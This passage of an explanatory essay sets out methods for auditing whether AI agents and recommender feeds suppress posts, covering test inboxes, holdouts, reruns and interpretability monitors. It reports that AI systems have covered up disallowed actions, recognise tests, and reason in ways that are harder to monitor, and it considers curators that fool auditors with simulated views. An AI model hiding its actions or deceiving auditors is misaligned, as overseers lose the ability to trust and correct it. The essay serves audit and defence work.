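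No public counter shows how many summaries included Ana's post. Auditors also can't compare her with similar authors in a shared feed, because each agent answers different requests using different private information. View counts may even overstate her reach, since X may count a view when Dev's agent loads the post in its browser, even if Dev never sees it.

Dev may also have wanted the omission. If he asks for three items, the agent has to leave out nearly everything. So an auditor must compare the summary with what his instructions would reasonably produce, and people may disagree about that. A summary can also include Ana's post but remove her point, which counting exposures would not detect.

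Forlini reports that OpenAI sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. Two identical requests could therefore go to different models and get different answers. An auditor needs to repeat each request to measure this variation before attributing a difference in answers to the author's name.

Agents are, however, easier to test than social media feeds in one respect. An auditor can create a private inbox, fill it with 40 messages and ask the agent to choose the five most important. The auditor then knows everything the agent could have chosen, which is rarely possible on X. Repeating the task with only one sender's name changed shows whether the name matters. If the agent picks that sender's message in 60 of 100 runs under one name and 40 of 100 under another, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.5% of the time, provided the runs are independent.

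A test like this can find a general preference for certain names, topics or styles, but it can't reproduce Dev's emails, his calendar and everything else his agent has learned about him. Only Dev can check his own case, by saving the material his agent could have used and comparing it with the summary. Since Dots are now available in the EU and the UK, users there can also ask OpenAI for the personal data it holds about them, though the data may not explain an omission.

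### How AI helps auditors

AI speeds up the slowest parts of an audit. Morosini and colleagues used a language model to run 1,120 test accounts, and models can classify far more posts than a research team could read. In Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok study, three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude Sonnet) voted on videos.

To check the models, the researchers then labelled 200 videos by hand, plus another 100 on which the models had disagreed about relevance. The models' F1 scores for identifying videos on the chosen topics were 0.88 on the first group and 0.80 on the second. F1 combines the share of relevant videos that the models found with the share of their selections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Errors at that rate matter less in a comparison of many accounts than in a claim about one missing post, which a person should check.

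AI can also help people read code, such as the 370,523 lines in X's August release. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that the most widely shared summary of that release came from Grok Bot, one of X's own AI accounts. Clayton Bax read the code himself and found the exemptions for prominent accounts, which he had not seen reported anywhere. An auditor can ask a model from another company to find the relevant files, but should check each claim against the lines it cites.

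The most useful technique would be to rerun the ranking model on altered inputs. X's design suits this because the model scores each post independently of the other candidates. An auditor could keep the viewer and the text the same, replace Ana with another author, and see whether the prediction changed. Repeating this for thousands of viewers would reveal a learned preference that has no rule or label behind it.

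A lower score for Ana could be fair, since a viewer may have ignored her posts for years. If the model relies on her writing style, changing only the name may make no difference, so the auditor should vary the style separately. The auditor would also have to rerun the rest of the system, because later steps adjust the scores.

Outsiders can practise the test on X's demonstration model. To find out how X ranks Ana, they would need the production model and a way to verify that X ran it, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

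### Looking inside the model

An auditor could also look at the internal calculations that lead a model to leave out a post. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic now puts more effort into this kind of monitoring because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Any explanation Dev's agent gave for leaving out Ana's post might therefore omit the real reason.

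Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and another rebuilds the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt numbers as close to the originals as possible. Some descriptions mentioned the user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. An auditor might use this technique to see whether an agent had inferred Ana's politics before dropping her post.

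The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An auditor could do the same by rerunning the task without the clues to Ana's politics. If the agent still dropped the post, its inference about her politics was probably not the reason.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

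The technique suits models that can write text, because it starts from copies of the model under study. X's ranking model predicts reactions instead, so auditors would need a different tool for it. Either way, auditors would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

### Testing the two strongest methods

Asking real people outside the platform and running a randomized holdout are the two methods most likely to still detect suppression when a capable AI does the curating. Both have weaknesses that matter more in that case.

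Ana should ask Dev by phone or in person whether her post is in his feed, and he should check while they talk, which gives the platform little chance to interfere. If she messages him on X first, X's software could read the message and put her post at the top of his feed. Email may not be safe either, because Dev's agent could answer it. Dev should look at his screen or a recording rather than rely on memory, since people forget most of what they scroll past.

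The greater problem is that Ana can call only a few of her followers. If a platform hides a post from 10 of her 1,000 followers and she phones 10 followers at random, she has only about a 10% chance of reaching someone affected. Her friends are a poor sample because the platform may show them more of her posts than it shows other followers. When she finds someone who missed the post, she can't tell from the call whether a rule or a prediction was responsible.

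A holdout can identify the cause of reduced reach across millions of viewers, but a learning system can carry the effects of a penalty into the comparison group. Suppose a penalty has cut the reach of Ana's posts from 400 followers to 200. Because fewer people react to her posts, the model learns to predict little interest in them. A year later, the platform lifts the penalty for a random group of viewers, and her posts reach that group at a rate that would amount to 280 of her followers overall. The holdout therefore measures a loss of 80 followers reached and misses the other 120.

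To avoid this, the platform should create the holdout before it introduces the penalty, and rank posts for that group with a model trained only on data from people the penalty doesn't affect. This costs more, and a small holdout may not provide enough data to train a good model.

The analysts also need to look beyond group averages. If a policy like Chen and Zaman's blocked equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing authors, comparing each side's total reach could show no difference. The analysts would detect the blocking by comparing which authors reached which viewers with and without the policy.

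Finally, someone must make sure that the records are accurate and complete. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An AI that runs a platform's ranking should not also control who enters the holdout or keep the only copy of the results. An outside auditor could combine the two methods by assigning viewers at random and asking some of them to record their screens.

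### Each method against the four changes

Researchers have documented learned preferences in a live feed and language models that recognize when they are being tested, but not a recommender that deceives auditors. Suppression that leaves averages even has been documented only in simulation, and simulated audiences are hypothetical. The table shows how well each method would work if a curator did all of these things.

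| Method | Learned preference, with no rule | Curator recognizes auditors | Group averages look even | Simulated replies and views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches from a second account | Fails: the post is still there to find | Partly works: an ordinary user's account is hard to recognize | Fails: a search does not show whose feed lost the post | Partly works: exposes replies that only the author can see |
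| The author's own view counts and experiments | Partly works: can show that a feature costs views, but not why | Partly works: the account is real, but a regular experiment has a pattern | Fails: losing a few viewers hardly changes the total | Fails: the platform supplies the numbers |
| Notices, label reports and data requests | Fails: there may be nothing to list | Works: needs no test accounts | Partly works: stored limits on particular viewers could appear | Fails: a platform that invents replies could also leave out the restriction |
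| Public view counts | Partly works: can show a gap, but not its cause | Works: needs no test accounts | Fails: compares groups, not pairs | Fails: the platform can invent views |
| Test accounts | Partly works: show which posts are missing, but not why | Fails: recognized accounts get a normal feed | Partly works: can find missing pairs, but not those of real users | Works: record feeds, not reactions |
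| Donated feeds | Partly works: show the loss for real viewers, but not its cause | Mostly works: donors have real histories, though a site may detect an extension | Works: auditors can compare pairs if enough followers take part | Works: record what reached real people |
| Asking people outside the platform | Partly works: confirms that a post is missing, but not why | Works: if the author asks by phone or in person | Partly works: finds missing pairs, but covers few viewers | Works: real people can say what they saw and wrote |
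| Randomized holdout | Partly works: needs something specific to remove, and learned effects can persist | Works: covers ordinary viewers, if the logs are honest | Works: if analysts compare pairs | Works: if it counts real exposures, not reactions |
| Rerunning the model on altered inputs | Works: shows which input changes the score | Partly works: real stored cases are harder to recognize than invented ones | Works: if auditors test individual pairs | Fails: a score does not show who saw the post |
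| Inspecting the model's internals | Partly works: may suggest a reason, which a rerun must confirm | Partly works: has revealed unspoken recognition of tests | Partly works: may reveal an aim, but not which viewers lost posts | Fails: does not show whether the audience is real |
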